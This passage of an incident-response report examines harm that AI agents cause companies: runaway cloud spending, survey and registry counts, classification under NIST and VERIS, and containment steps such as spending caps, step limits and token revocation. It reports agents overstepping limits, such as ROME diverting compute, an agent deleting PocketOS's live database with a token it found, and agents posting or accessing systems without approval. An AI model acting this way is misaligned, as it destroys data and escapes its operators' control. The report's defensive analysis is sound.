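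The match between the alerts and the agent's own records makes an outside attacker much less likely. The paper's account doesn't give the amount of computing power lost or the number of training episodes involved, so the size of the loss is unknown.

ROME's behaviour is weak evidence about office agents because the model was still in training, trying out actions at great scale, and most employees don't have a cluster of graphics processors for an agent to divert. Alibaba's investigation is more relevant. The first warning came from the firewall, not from anyone watching the agent, and the team could not tell at first whether an intruder was responsible. A company that finds unexplained servers in its cloud account will face the same uncertainty.

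### When is overspending a security incident?

Uber's overspending in 2026 was a budgeting failure. Fortune (2026) reports that the company used up its annual budget for AI coding tools in four months, after it set up an internal leaderboard to encourage staff to use them. No particular agent needed to be stopped, because the agents were following employees' requests and employees were using them as managers had asked. The developer Willison (2026) adds in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular these tools would become.

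Uber responded to its overspending by making better use of caching, changing its default model settings and showing engineers what they were spending, according to *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026). Its chief technology officer said that the cost per token had fallen, but did not say whether the company was using more or less computing power overall.

The DN42 bill is different because the agent rented far more server capacity than the job needed and then duplicated it, and someone had to shut the servers down. At a company, this would be an internally caused incident.

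A smaller case falls between these two. Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of the software company Maxio, checked his phone at dinner and saw that his weekend coding session had cost $1,000. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*, reports that the charges went automatically, in steps of $1,000, to a card set to renew. Jenkins had started the session and the card was working as arranged, so this was poor budgeting if the agent was just doing expensive work, but a small internally caused incident if it was repeating useless steps after he had left.

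The security team should look at any sudden, unexplained bill before it goes to the finance department, because theft can look the same as a runaway agent. InfoQ also describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 for a single day. Attackers had stolen its access keys and used them to run AI models. The agency could not have told from the invoice alone whether the cause was theft or a runaway agent of its own. Records of which credential made the requests, and from where, are much more useful, and they matter more on the first day than the severity rating.

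### Caps, step limits and separate quotas

Under a hard cap, the provider or the company's own gateway refuses further requests once spending reaches a set amount. Prepaid credit works the same way, unless the account is topped up automatically, as Jenkins's was.

Spending can still exceed a cap if the cap counts each request only after it has finished. Suppose twenty agents are near the end of the 400-step run, where a single uncached request costs about $2.45. If all twenty send a request when only $1 remains, the company spends about $48 more than the cap. The gateway can prevent this by reserving the maximum cost of each request before sending the request.

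Willison, citing Bloomberg, reports that Uber now allows each employee $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool. The allowances are separate, so a runaway agent in one tool can waste at most $1,500 and leaves the employee's other tools working. But 1,000 engineers with two tools each could still spend $3 million a month within the limit, so it doesn't replace a budget for the whole company.

A step limit ends a run after a fixed number of steps, regardless of the model's output. It works well against endless loops because the last steps are the most expensive. The limit has to cover the agent and all its helpers combined, or an agent with a limit of 100 steps can start ten helpers with 100 steps each. Google's engineers handle a similar problem with time by giving a request one deadline, and every further request it causes inherits the remaining time. A harness can pass down a budget of steps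 or money in the same way. Background jobs need their own expiry time because they continue after the agent's last step.

Low limits interrupt legitimate work. In *TraceLab*'s data, a cap of about $13 per session would have interrupted one session in ten, and some of those were probably long, useful tasks. It is better for the harness to pause at the limit and continue only if the employee approves.

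Separate quotas protect other people from an agent's mistakes. If an agent shares a key with the program that answers customers, a runaway agent could hit the key's hard spending cap and cut off that program too. If the agent has its own key and allowance, it can run out while the customer service program keeps working. Quotas also protect services inside the company. Google suggests limiting any one client to 25% of a service's capacity, which wastes some capacity at quiet times but prevents a single faulty agent from using all of it.

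An alert does not limit spending. After an agent crosses the alert threshold, the further loss equals its rate of spending multiplied by the time until somebody stops it. The DN42 agent spent about $270 an hour, if the cost was spread evenly over a day. If an alert had arrived at 2 a.m. and the operator had read it at 8 a.m., the agent would have spent about another $1,600 in between, and more while the operator worked out how to stop it.

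The alert may also arrive late, because AWS's budget tools rely on billing data that, according to InfoQ, lags by up to 24 hours. Even an automatic response to overspending can therefore come a day after the money is spent. AWS's activity log records a new server within minutes, so an alert based on that log would have given the DN42 operator a chance to act while the bill was still small. InfoQ also recommends running each agent in a separate cloud account with a rule that blocks large servers. With that rule, AWS would have refused the agent's request for the five servers even if no one was awake.

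## How common are these incidents?

Nobody has measured how often AI agents harm the companies that use them. Most published figures come from collections of public reports, which leave out incidents that companies don't disclose, and from surveys, most of which security vendors paid for. The figures range from a few dozen cases worldwide to 98% of the organisations in one survey.

### Collections of public reports

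For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by Cyera, which sells data security software, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 publicly reported AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. Their sources were incident databases, the security press and accounts by people who use the tools. They judged 344 of the incidents relevant to companies. In 188 of those, an AI system harmed a company's production systems with no attacker involved.

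Halamish and Tokarev's breakdown doesn't match either total. It lists 59 cases of missing or bypassed access controls, 22 of exposure and 137 of "real-world damage", a total of 218. That could be consistent with 188 if some incidents fall into two categories, but they don't say that any do. The smaller numbers are also inconsistent. The text lists 65 deletions, 23 cases of hidden corruption and 19 of financial harm, while the chart shows 69, 29 and 10. The number of exposure cases is 22 in one place and 18 in another. Deletion still makes up about half of the real-world damage with either count, but 188 is best treated as a rough figure.

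Claude Opus 4.7, a language model, cleaned and clustered the 7,246 records before people reviewed the results. Halamish and Tokarev don't report how often the reviewers overruled it. Some of their examples would not meet this report's working definition, such as robotaxis that stranded passengers and a leak of customer records that they trace to a publicly accessible database. Other examples each rely on a single user's complaint on GitHub.

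Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) used stricter rules in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 types of source, required a supporting quotation for every record and merged duplicates, which left 487 records. Only 92 were failures with no adversary, and 87 of those did actual harm. Many of the 92 involved physical machines, or people who acted on an AI's output. In 38 of the 92, a generative AI system took the harmful action itself, and 34 of those did actual harm. Cyera's figure is more than five times as high, probably because the two teams accepted different kinds of evidence. Kumar and colleagues also work for a company that sells agent security, a conflict of interest they disclose.

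Even public incidents are easy to miss. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared incidents with "agent" in the title in two large public collections. The AIAAIC repository had 20 and the AI Incident Database had 16, but only six were in both. AIAAIC thus held 37.5% of the AI Incident Database's cases. If it held the same share of all such cases, the total would be about 53, whereas the two collections together list only 30. The true total is probably higher still, because famous cases tend to get into both collections, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

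That estimate covers only incidents that were made public. A company that has lost data to its own agent usually has little to gain from announcing it. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club are exceptions because their founders chose to write publicly about their incidents, while the Meta and Amazon cases reached the press through internal documents or unnamed employees. Halamish and Tokarev accept that their data overrepresents dramatic incidents and undercounts those that leave no trace.

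### What the surveys counted

Surveys can uncover unpublished incidents, because respondents can report them without naming their employer. The results vary widely. AAP reports that 98% of organisations in an Economist Enterprise study had experienced a "disruptive" agent-related incident. ETV Bharat's *Majority Of Indian Firms Hit By AI Agent Incident* (2026) cites a ServiceNow survey in which 92% of Indian organisations reported an agent security incident in the past year. In other surveys, the share was closer to half. Much of the difference comes from what each survey asked.

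In a Trellix survey, respondents at 95% of companies linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to at least one insider incident in the past 12 months, according to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*. Insider incidents are security incidents that involve people or systems a company already trusts. The agent did not necessarily cause the incident. The figure could include, for example, a salesperson who used an agent to steal the client list.

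Trellix also broke incidents down by cause. Among the 587 companies that had any insider incident, careless or accidental actions by staff made up 43% of incidents on average, deliberate abuse 29%, and AI or autonomous systems 28%. These shares don't show how often AI incidents happen, because a company with four insider incidents a year and a company with 400 could both attribute about 28% to AI.

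In Salt Security's *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026), 49.8% of respondents confirmed or suspected that an agent had taken an action in the past 12 months that their organisation "did not intend, expect, or explicitly authorize". In its headline, the company rounds this to 50% and treats the suspected cases as confirmed. The figure may also include actions that did no harm.

Of the respondents who answered yes, 41.9% said an agent had modified or deleted data, which is about 21% of the whole sample. About 16% of the whole sample said an agent had accessed data it should not have, and the two groups may overlap. The 21% figure is probably the closest measure of data loss in these surveys, though it includes suspected incidents and harmless changes.

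Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, surveyed 202 respondents for Cequence Security. Agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of organisations, according to *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026). This includes 29% that reported measurable impact and about 36% that caught a near miss in time. Just over a third knew of no such action and 1% were unsure, according to TechInformed. The 29% is a better guide to how common incidents are, because the 65% includes near misses. Its margin of error would be about six percentage points even if EMA had picked the respondents at random.

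BlackFog's survey covered data exposure through any kind of AI. Nearly half of the security leaders surveyed said their organisation had experienced it, and 77% of those said an approved tool was involved, according to LBC's *Sensitive data exposed through workplace AI*. More than a third of all respondents therefore had an exposure that a ban on unapproved tools might not have prevented. However, these figures would include cases where an employee pasted a contract into a chatbot and no agent took any action. LBC also notes that the research does not establish when the incidents happened or whether the information became public.

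The sponsors have a commercial interest in high figures, which can affect how they describe the results. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 8% of respondents said their agents never exceed their intended permissions. The chief executive of Zenity, which paid for the survey and helped write the questions, called such violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". That figure appears to include everyone who did not answer "never". The largest group, 53%, said their agents exceeded permissions "occasionally or sometimes", according to a separate Cloud Security Alliance article.

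| Sponsor | What the sponsor sells | Respondents | What they reported | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrik | Backup and recovery software | Over 800 business decision-makers, all with agents in live use | Disruptive agent-related incident | 98% | AAP |
| Trellix | Security software | 600 heads of security at companies with over 1,000 staff | Insider incident linked to an agent or other autonomous system | 95% | Help Net Security |
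| ServiceNow | Business software, including tools for managing agents | 500 security leaders in India | Agent security incident | 92% | ETV Bharat |
| Cequence | Protection for applications and agents | 202 IT and security leaders | Agent acted out of scope | 65% | Mascellino |
| Salt Security | Protection for APIs and agents | Over 380 security and technology professionals | Unintended action, confirmed or suspected | 49.8% | Salt Security |
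| BlackFog | Software that blocks data transfers | 400 security decision-makers in the UK and US | Sensitive information exposed through AI | Nearly half | LBC |
| Zenity | Agent security software | 445 IT and security professionals | Security incident involving an agent | 47% | Cloud Security Alliance |

The samples also differ. Everyone in the Rubrik study already ran agents, while EMA's sample included companies that were only evaluating them, according to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*. About 86% of Salt's respondents had at least one agent, according to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*.

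O'Reilly, a publisher of technical books and training, surveyed 209 security professionals in September 2026. Over half said that colleagues at least occasionally put sensitive data into unapproved AI tools (Markovic, 2026, *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge*). O'Reilly has less to gain than BlackFog from alarming companies about agents, so this makes BlackFog's result more believable, although O'Reilly asked about employees' habits and not about incidents.

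Surveys can also undercount incidents, because companies can't report what they didn't notice. Only 12.5% of Salt's respondents could consistently trace all their agents' actions from instruction to outcome. ITPro reports that in an earlier survey for the security firm Aembit, 68% of organisations could not accurately distinguish an agent's activity from a person's. Salt also found that only 17.5% could automatically stop an agent that behaved unexpectedly, so in most companies an unintended action can continue until a person steps in.

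### Why more incidents need not mean a higher rate

Many companies can't calculate an annual incident rate per agent because they don't know how many agents they have. In EMA's survey, 47% of respondents had no reliable inventory. A rate per task would be better, since one agent may run once a month and another all day, but none of the surveys above includes the number of tasks.

The share of companies that have had an incident is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks their agents carry out. If agents at every company cause an incident in one task out of 100,000, a company with 50,000 agent tasks a year has a 39% chance of at least one incident that year, while a company with 250,000 has a 92% chance. A survey of heavier users would therefore produce a much higher figure, even though the agents are equally reliable.

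Counts of public reports have a similar problem. The number of reports equals the number of tasks, multiplied by the rate of incidents per task, multiplied by the share of incidents that somebody publishes. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | 10 million | 50 million |
| Incidents per task | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Incidents | 100 | 250 |
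| Share published | 10% | 20% |
| Public reports | 10 | 50 |

The reports increase fivefold in the second year, although each task is half as risky as before. The rise would still matter to a response team because it has more incidents to handle.

Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp increase from December. They attribute the increase to companies letting agents do more without supervision. That may be part of the reason, but far more people were also using agents. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic has also reported that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity more than doubled after late 2025.

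Comparing surveys from different years doesn't reveal a trend either. In 2025, 80% of organisations in a survey for the security firm SailPoint had seen unintended actions by their agents, according to AIwire's *SailPoint Research Reveals AI Agents as Enterprise Security Blind Spot* (2025). Salt's figure a year later was 49.8%, but the two companies surveyed different people with different questions, so the lower figure doesn't show that agents had improved.

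### A count with a denominator

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, come closest to measuring a rate. They collected 20,574 real sessions with coding agents from 1,639 software projects. A language model searched the sessions for moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it did, and a second pass removed claims that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118 episodes. In about 90% of these, the only harm was extra effort for the developer or lost trust in the agent.

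Eleven episodes, or one for every 1,870 sessions, caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleting uncommitted work or finalising a release without permission. With so few cases, the true rate for sessions like these could easily be anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in 3,700. Another 1,361 episodes caused damage that was easy to reverse, mostly to code, such as a broken build. If these count as incidents too, the rate is about 125 times higher, at one for every 15 sessions.

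The study has other weaknesses. The model's severity ratings matched those of human experts only 64% of the time in a test sample. The developers had all made their logs public, so private company projects are largely missing. Tang and colleagues counted only problems that a developer mentioned in the conversation, so an unnoticed deletion would not appear.

The researchers found that problems became less frequent per user message between February 2025 and April 2026, a period that includes the start of the jump in Cyera's count. This is some evidence that greater use explains part of the jump. But most of the problems were minor, and 11 cases are too few to show whether serious damage became rarer.

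Anthropic used Claude to classify 998,481 tool requests from its business customers and other developers. Of these, 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Most were presumably what the user wanted, so the figure is a rough estimate of how often a mistake would be permanent, not of how often mistakes happen.

A large company with many agents should expect some unintended actions from them each year, and a substantial minority of such companies report real consequences. Serious damage appears to be rare in any single coding session. Nobody has a comparable figure for agents that handle documents and email, and the evidence is not enough to determine whether agents make more mistakes than employees doing the same work.

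The most common kind of harm is also unclear. Deletions lead Cyera's list, but that may be partly because a missing database is easier to notice than a salary file that an agent showed to the wrong person. A company can estimate its own incident rate by logging its agents' tasks, incidents and near misses, but the estimate will leave out exposures that nobody notices.

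## How should responders classify an agent incident, compared with a lost laptop?

To classify an incident, a response team decides what kind of problem it has and how quickly to act. A lost laptop is easy to classify because security teams have had decades of practice. Twenty years ago, lost or stolen devices such as laptops and memory sticks caused 45% of data breaches, according to IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025). Teams' current routine depends on several assumptions about the device, most of which are wrong for an agent.

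### What the laptop routine assumes

*Privacy and Information Security*, from the University of California's agriculture division (UC ANR), gives staff a typical routine for a lost laptop. They first determine whether it was encrypted. They then deactivate its work logins or change the passwords, file a police report, and check whether it held other people's personal information.

In *Lost and Stolen Assets*, Verizon, an American telecoms company that publishes a yearly study of data breaches, reduces the problem of a missing device to three questions: what was on it, how it was protected, and how the company will respond. Whether the device was lost or stolen often makes little difference, because the company will probably wipe it remotely either way.

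A team can answer these questions quickly if four things are true:

- The company roughly knows what the laptop held.
- Encryption largely settles whether a stranger can read it.
- The originals of most files survive elsewhere.
- The laptop does nothing further by itself.

There are exceptions to all four. In Verizon's 2024 data, 181 of 199 incidents involving lost or stolen assets led to confirmed data disclosure, so encryption didn't protect most of them. But the category includes paper documents, and companies probably have less reason to report a missing laptop whose data nobody can read. Syracuse University's *Device Theft and Loss* describes encryption as the difference between "a costly data breach and a manageable inconvenience".

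### Do the assumptions hold for an agent?

The closest equivalent to a laptop's contents is everything the agent can reach or do, including with credentials it finds while working. This is harder to list than the files on a disk. If a responder had asked PocketOS's staff which systems an agent working in staging could reach, they might well have left out the live database.

An agent can leave better evidence than a lost laptop, because the harness and the file store may log every document it opens, while nobody records what a stranger reads on the laptop. If an agent could reach 200,000 files and complete logs show that it read 50, the team needs to assess only those 50 for exposure. Until the team has those logs, it should assume that the agent may have read any file it could reach.

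Encryption protects the data on a lost laptop because the finder doesn't have the key. An agent uses a login that the file store accepts, so the store normally decrypts files for it. Some documents have their own encryption, which may keep an agent out, but most office files don't. Encryption also doesn't prevent deletion, because an agent can delete a volume it can't read.

Laptops mostly hold copies of files that the company also keeps on a server. An agent often works on the server's version, so it may damage the originals. Backups can disappear too, as they did at DataTalks.Club. Responders should therefore confirm that a usable copy exists before they rate the incident as minor.

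A lost laptop usually becomes more dangerous only if somebody finds it and gets into it. An agent may be on step 40 of 400 when the first complaint arrives, and it may have started helpers or scheduled jobs that will continue after it stops. But the PocketOS deletion was over in nine seconds, so responders can't tell from the damage alone whether more will follow.

### What the two cases have in common

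An agent incident, like a lost laptop, may involve no attacker. VERIS (Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing) is the classification scheme behind Verizon's breach reports. Its *Topic Specific Guidance* recommends recording a missing device as lost unless there is good reason to suspect theft, because people lose devices far more often than thieves take them.

The evidence for presuming an accident is much weaker for an agent incident than for a lost laptop. Cases with no attacker make up about 19% of Kumar and colleagues' registry but about 55% of the company incidents in Halamish and Tokarev's collection, and the two figures are too far apart to support a default. It is safer to record the cause as unknown until responders can tell from the logs whether the agent was following someone's hidden instructions.

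A live login can also matter in both cases. The *Lost or Stolen Laptop Response Playbook*, from the security consultancy FRSecure, tells responders to ask whether the device was logged in to any accounts. If someone leaves an unlocked laptop on a train with a mailbox open, disk encryption doesn't help, and whoever picks it up can act with the employee's permissions. This kind of laptop loss is the most like an agent incident, because the harm depends on what the login allows as well as what the disk holds.

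A single incident can also involve both a lost laptop and an agent. The laptop may hold the access keys for an agent, so responders should check for those keys when they establish what was on it. If the agent runs on a cloud server, it may keep running after the laptop is lost.

### NIST's categories

NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (Revision 2, 2012), the standard American guidance until 2025, listed eight "attack vectors". A lost laptop came under "Loss or Theft of Equipment". Another vector, "Improper Usage", covered incidents caused by an authorised user breaking the organisation's acceptable use policy. NIST's example was a user who installs file-sharing software that leads to the loss of sensitive data.

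If an employee connects an unapproved agent and it exposes files, the incident fits NIST's "Improper Usage" category well. But if the company approved the agent and the employee followed every rule, no category fits, because NIST's guide limits "Other" to attacks. NIST meant the list to help organisations write handling procedures for common kinds of incident, not to be a definitive classification.

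The guide's three rating scales are more useful for agents:

- Functional impact runs from "None" to "High", depending on how many critical services the organisation can no longer provide and to whom.
- Information impact records whether anyone accessed private or proprietary data, and whether sensitive or proprietary data was changed or deleted.
- Recoverability has four levels. "Regular" means that recovery time is predictable with existing resources, and "Supplemented" that it is predictable with additional ones. "Extended" means that recovery time is unpredictable and the organisation needs outside help. "Not Recoverable" means that recovery is impossible, for example because sensitive data is already public.

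Responders should expect to change an incident's rating as they learn more. PocketOS would have rated its incident "Extended" on the Saturday, but it had its data back by Monday.

None of the scales measures money. If an agent runs up a large bill but leaves every file and service intact, the incident is rated "None" for both functional and information impact.

Nelson and colleagues dropped the list of vectors and the rating tables from Revision 3 in 2025 because, they explain, the details of incident response change too often and vary too much between organisations for a single static publication. They still advise organisations to sort incidents by type, and give data breach, ransomware, account takeover and denial of service as examples. Revision 3 no longer has a category for lost laptops and does not add one for agent errors.

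Revision 3 also suggests factors for setting priorities: how critical the affected asset is, the functional and data impact, the stage of the observed activity, the characteristics of the threat actor, and recoverability. These all apply to an agent incident except the threat actor, since an agent's mistake may not involve one. If a company's incident form requires a threat actor, responders may name the employee just to complete it.

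### Who is the actor when an agent makes a mistake?

VERIS describes an incident by its actor, action, asset and attribute: who affected the asset, what they did, which asset it was, and how it was affected. Under the guidance, an encrypted laptop that an employee has lost gets these entries:

- Actor: internal, an ordinary user, with no motive because the loss was unintentional.
- Action: error, specifically loss through carelessness.
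- Asset: a laptop.
- Attributes: confidentiality and availability, with data disclosure marked "No".

If the laptop was not encrypted, disclosure becomes "Potentially". It becomes "Yes" if there is evidence that an unauthorised person obtained the data.

These three values work well for exposures by agents. According to VERIS's *Security Attributes*, disclosure is "Potentially" when somebody accidentally publishes private data on a website and there is no evidence that anyone viewed it. The Meta exposure would get the same value. Responders could record the exposure without first deciding whether it counts as harm if nobody viewed the data.

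The actor is harder to choose. VERIS's *Threat Actors* (2014) defines actors as entities that cause or contribute to an incident, whether or not they mean to, and divides them into external, internal and partner. "Entity" might include a program, but Verizon explains "actor" as "Who is behind the event?", and its examples are both people, a criminal who sends phishing emails and an employee who leaves documents in a seat pocket. An agent's mistake has three possible actors.

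The first is the employee who set up or ran the agent. This is consistent with the laptop case and fits DataTalks.Club, where Grigorev let the agent run the destructive command. It fits PocketOS less well, because Crane did not ask for the deletion or know about it until afterwards.

Responders could also record the AI vendor as a partner, which is reasonable if a faulty update caused the harm. But if companies did this for every mistake a model makes, the same few vendors would appear as actors in nearly all agent incidents, and analysts would learn very little from that.

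Finally, a company could add the agent as a new kind of actor. This describes the PocketOS deletion most directly, but another VERIS rule leaves out people whose only role was a contributory error. The guidance gives the example of an insider who misconfigures an application that somebody else then breaches. If the agent were the actor at PocketOS, the person who left the token in a file might be left out of the record, even though token storage is one of the easiest things to fix.

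Under the current scheme, the best choice is usually to record the person who set up or ran the agent as an internal actor and the action as an error, then add a label to show that an agent carried it out. Recording the person this way identifies whose agent it was without assigning blame. If the agent was unapproved, responders can add misuse as a second action, because VERIS already classifies the use of unapproved software as misuse.

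There is no sign of a 2026 revision that settles the question. In August 2026, the main page of the VERIS code repository still listed version 1.3.2, although the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group that maps security schemes to one another, already used version 1.3.7. The page's main proposal for version 2.0 is to record the order of events. The proposal does not mention AI agents, but it would help with them because their incidents develop over many steps. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the latest of its yearly breach reports, still has one chapter each on actors, actions, assets and attributes.

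Verizon classifies other AI incidents under its existing categories. Its 2026 report ranks using unapproved AI tools as the third most common non-malicious insider action in data-loss incidents, according to TechNadu. In these cases, employees typically submit source code or other company data to an AI service, so the employee is clearly the actor.

Schemes designed around attacks are less useful. ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, doesn't cover unintentional errors, so the Center for Threat-Informed Defense could not match VERIS's error category to it. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry project Coalition for Secure AI, sorts AI security incidents into five domains: data, model, deployment, infrastructure and user interaction. Most of its incident types are attacks, such as data poisoning and prompt injection. Its summary separately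 lists "Unexpected/Harmful Outputs", but this refers to what a model generates and would be an awkward label for a deleted database.

### A proposal for reporting agent incidents

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to decide what a report on a compromised agent should contain. They argue that a single input and output may be enough to describe an incident with an ordinary AI system, but that an agent incident develops through a series of steps. Their scheme has 17 elements in three groups:

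- The agent and what it did: its messages, its reasoning text, the data it read and changed, where outside data came from, and how much autonomy it had.
- Its capabilities: its tools, its effects on the operating system, its identity and login tokens, the limits of what it should trust, and who delegated the task.
- Any other agents involved: how the system was organised, which agents actually ran, how they coordinated, and what messages they exchanged.

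The scheme is for attacks, but Pustozerova and colleagues say its description of the agent could also be used for incidents that an AI caused. They mention recent cases at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents exceeded their intended boundaries and gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

When an incident has no attacker, the most useful part of the scheme is the comparison between what an agent's design allowed and what the agent did. The scheme records both for autonomy, tools and the organisation of multiple agents. The comparison would show that the agent at Meta posted to a forum without approval, and that the agent at PocketOS used a token for something other than its intended purpose.

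Pustozerova and colleagues also want reports to trace delegation and changes to an agent's memory, mainly to find where a breach began or whether someone tampered with the agent. The same records could show that a helper agent misunderstood its instructions, or that an agent relied on an outdated note. The paper lists causes that don't require an attacker, including a faulty tool, the wrong choice of tool and incorrect arguments.

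However, none of the 17 elements directly records how much data the company lost, what the incident cost, whether a backup exists or whether the agent is still running. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest adding their elements to existing reporting schemes, which could supply some of this information. The full list is too long for the first hour of an incident, and they leave open which elements should be mandatory. The scheme is preliminary, and they don't report testing it on real cases.

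### Five questions for classifying an agent incident

A response team can get a workable classification by combining parts of these schemes with a few additions. No published scheme has this exact set of questions or asks them in this order:

1. Is the agent, or anything it started, still acting? If nobody knows, the team should assume that it is. NIST's 2012 guide told responders to consider the likely future impact of an incident they had not contained, and Revision 3 includes the stage of activity among its factors. Asking this separately, and before anything else, is an addition.
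2. What is the agent's reach? The Coalition for Secure AI recommends assessing an incident's "blast radius", and Pustozerova and colleagues record the agent's tools and credentials. Counting credentials that the agent could find is an addition, and PocketOS is the reason for it.
3. What has the effect been? The answer uses VERIS's attributes and its three values for disclosure. Money spent is an addition.
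4. Can the company reverse the effect? NIST's four levels of recoverability work here unchanged.
5. What was the cause? VERIS supplies the distinction between actor and action. The possible answers are an addition: the agent's own choice, a person's instruction, a person who acted on the agent's output, a product fault, an attacker, or unknown.

The cause comes last because it usually takes longest to establish, and people may never agree on it, as with the Kiro outage at Amazon. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that there may be no single truth about an incident in which people and agents interact. But any sign of an attacker should change the response immediately.

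The table applies the questions to four cases. The PocketOS answers are the ones available on the Saturday after the deletion. The runaway loop is the earlier example of an agent stuck for a whole weekend, without caching.

| | PocketOS | Meta exposure | Runaway loop | Encrypted lost laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still acting? | No: the deletion took nine seconds | Not the agent, but the access stayed open for about two hours | Yes, until somebody stops it | No |
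| Reach | The whole Railway account | The internal forum, then whatever the employee could change | Its model budget and any system its tools can use | An unreadable disk and any live logins |
| Effect | Live database lost and backups apparently gone | Confidential data open to unauthorised staff; disclosure "Potentially" | About $2,400 spent; no data lost | Device lost; disclosure "No" |
| Reversible? | "Extended" | "Regular" for closing the access; "Not Recoverable" for anything people read | "Regular" for services; the money may be gone | "Regular" if backups are current |
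| Cause | The agent's choice, using a token it found | An employee followed wrong advice that the agent posted without approval | The agent kept trying with no limit on steps or spending | An employee's carelessness |

If the team deals with any live logins, the answer to every question about a lost encrypted laptop indicates low severity, so a short routine is enough.

The runaway loop needs attention first even though its effect is small, because the cost is still rising and the agent may be able to change other systems. Ranking incidents only by whether the agent is still running would have put PocketOS far too low, because its agent had finished but the company still needed urgent help with recovery. An incident should be urgent if the agent is still acting and can reach something the company can't restore, or if the damage has already stopped an essential service. If the agent has finished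 and the repair is "Regular", the incident can usually wait until morning.

Considering only the agent's reach can miss harm, as in the Meta case, where the harm came through a person's permissions. When a person acts on an agent's output, responders also need to ask what that person could change.

### Is a new category necessary?

A company could reasonably object to creating a new category for agent incidents, because many look like ordinary access failures. Amazon took this view of the Kiro outage. The Railway customer who deleted the wrong volume by hand used the same API call as PocketOS's agent. A company that filed two such incidents under different headings might miss their shared remedy.

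Responders would also disagree about what belongs in a new category. Pustozerova and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between AI incidents and other security incidents is hard to define. If an employee runs a deletion command that an agent wrote, one team might call it an AI incident and another a user error.

But "access failure" doesn't describe every case well. The agent at Meta did its damage by giving bad advice, and a runaway loop can spend a lot of money without exceeding its permissions. The label also doesn't remind responders to check whether the agent is still running, or whether colleagues use other agents with the same settings. Those checks matter because another copy of the agent may make the same choice an hour later, whereas a person who deletes the wrong volume will probably be more careful next time.

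A company can handle these differences within its existing categories, such as data loss or exposure, by adding the five questions and a field for whether an agent was involved. The PocketOS deletion and the Railway customer's mistake would then both count as data loss, and the company could still find and count all its agent incidents.

The field should allow "suspected" as well as "yes" and "no". When Mastiff's edited season disappeared, the right answer would have been "suspected", and Mastiff could have changed it to "no" after TV4 investigated and blamed human error.

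## How is a running agent contained, compared with a lost laptop?

Containment means stopping an incident from doing further harm, before anyone repairs the damage. With a lost laptop, the main worry is that a stranger will read its data or use its logins, so the security team cuts off its access and erases it. An agent may still be running when the team hears about the incident, possibly on a server the company doesn't own. The team then has to stop the agent as well as cut off its access.

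### The steps for a lost device

Many companies manage their laptops and phones with software such as Microsoft's Intune, which sends commands to a device over the internet. The usual response to a loss has five steps:

1. Report: the employee tells the security team when and where they last had the device, so that the team can start.
2. Lock: the team locks the screen remotely, which protects a device that the employee left unlocked.
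3. Revoke sessions: the team cancels the logins still open on the device, so that whoever has it can't use the employee's mailbox or files.
4. Wipe: the team erases the device, so that nobody can recover data from it later.
5. Replace: the company issues a new device and restores the employee's files from a server or backup.

NIST's *Guidelines for Managing the Security of Mobile Devices in the Enterprise* (2023) cover phones and tablets, but the same reasoning applies to laptops. NIST recommends wiping a device when an untrusted person might recover its data, and warns that the company has limited ability to recover the data itself afterwards. That is a reason to confirm first that the device is really missing. In a one-page checklist from Compare the Cloud, confirming the loss takes five minutes, locating, locking and wiping the device takes ten more, and revoking access comes after that.

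It would be better to revoke access earlier. Microsoft's *Troubleshooting device actions in Intune* explains that a device has to be online to receive a remote command, and that a wipe stays pending while the device is offline. If a thief never connects the laptop, the wipe never runs, and only encryption protects the disk. Sessions are revoked on the servers that hold the company's data, so revoking them works even if the laptop is offline.

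### Which of these steps stop an agent?

Locking a laptop's screen doesn't stop the programs running on it, so an agent there can keep working. Wiping the laptop stops the agent but also erases any records the agent kept there. Wiping doesn't affect an agent that runs in the cloud, because the employee only typed the request on the laptop, and the harness and its token are on the provider's server.

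Revoking the agent's access works best, and the responder should do this by removing the agent's grant in the file store's settings. Many teams start by changing the employee's password, but that may not stop the agent, because an OAuth token is separate from the password. Some services cancel some tokens when the password changes, while others leave them working. Even after the responder removes the grant, the agent may hold a temporary token that the store accepts until it expires, often for about an hour, so the responder should also check the store's activity log to see whether the requests have stopped.

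### An order for containing an agent

The Coalition for Secure AI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) have both published advice on stopping agents, but neither gives a full sequence for an agent that has simply made a mistake. The following order combines their advice with lessons from the incidents described earlier:

1. Pause the agent and its scheduled jobs. A pause keeps the harness from carrying out more tool requests but preserves the agent's working text. Each scheduled job needs its own pause because it can start a fresh run later.
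2. Revoke the agent's tokens and any others it may have found, such as keys in files it has opened.
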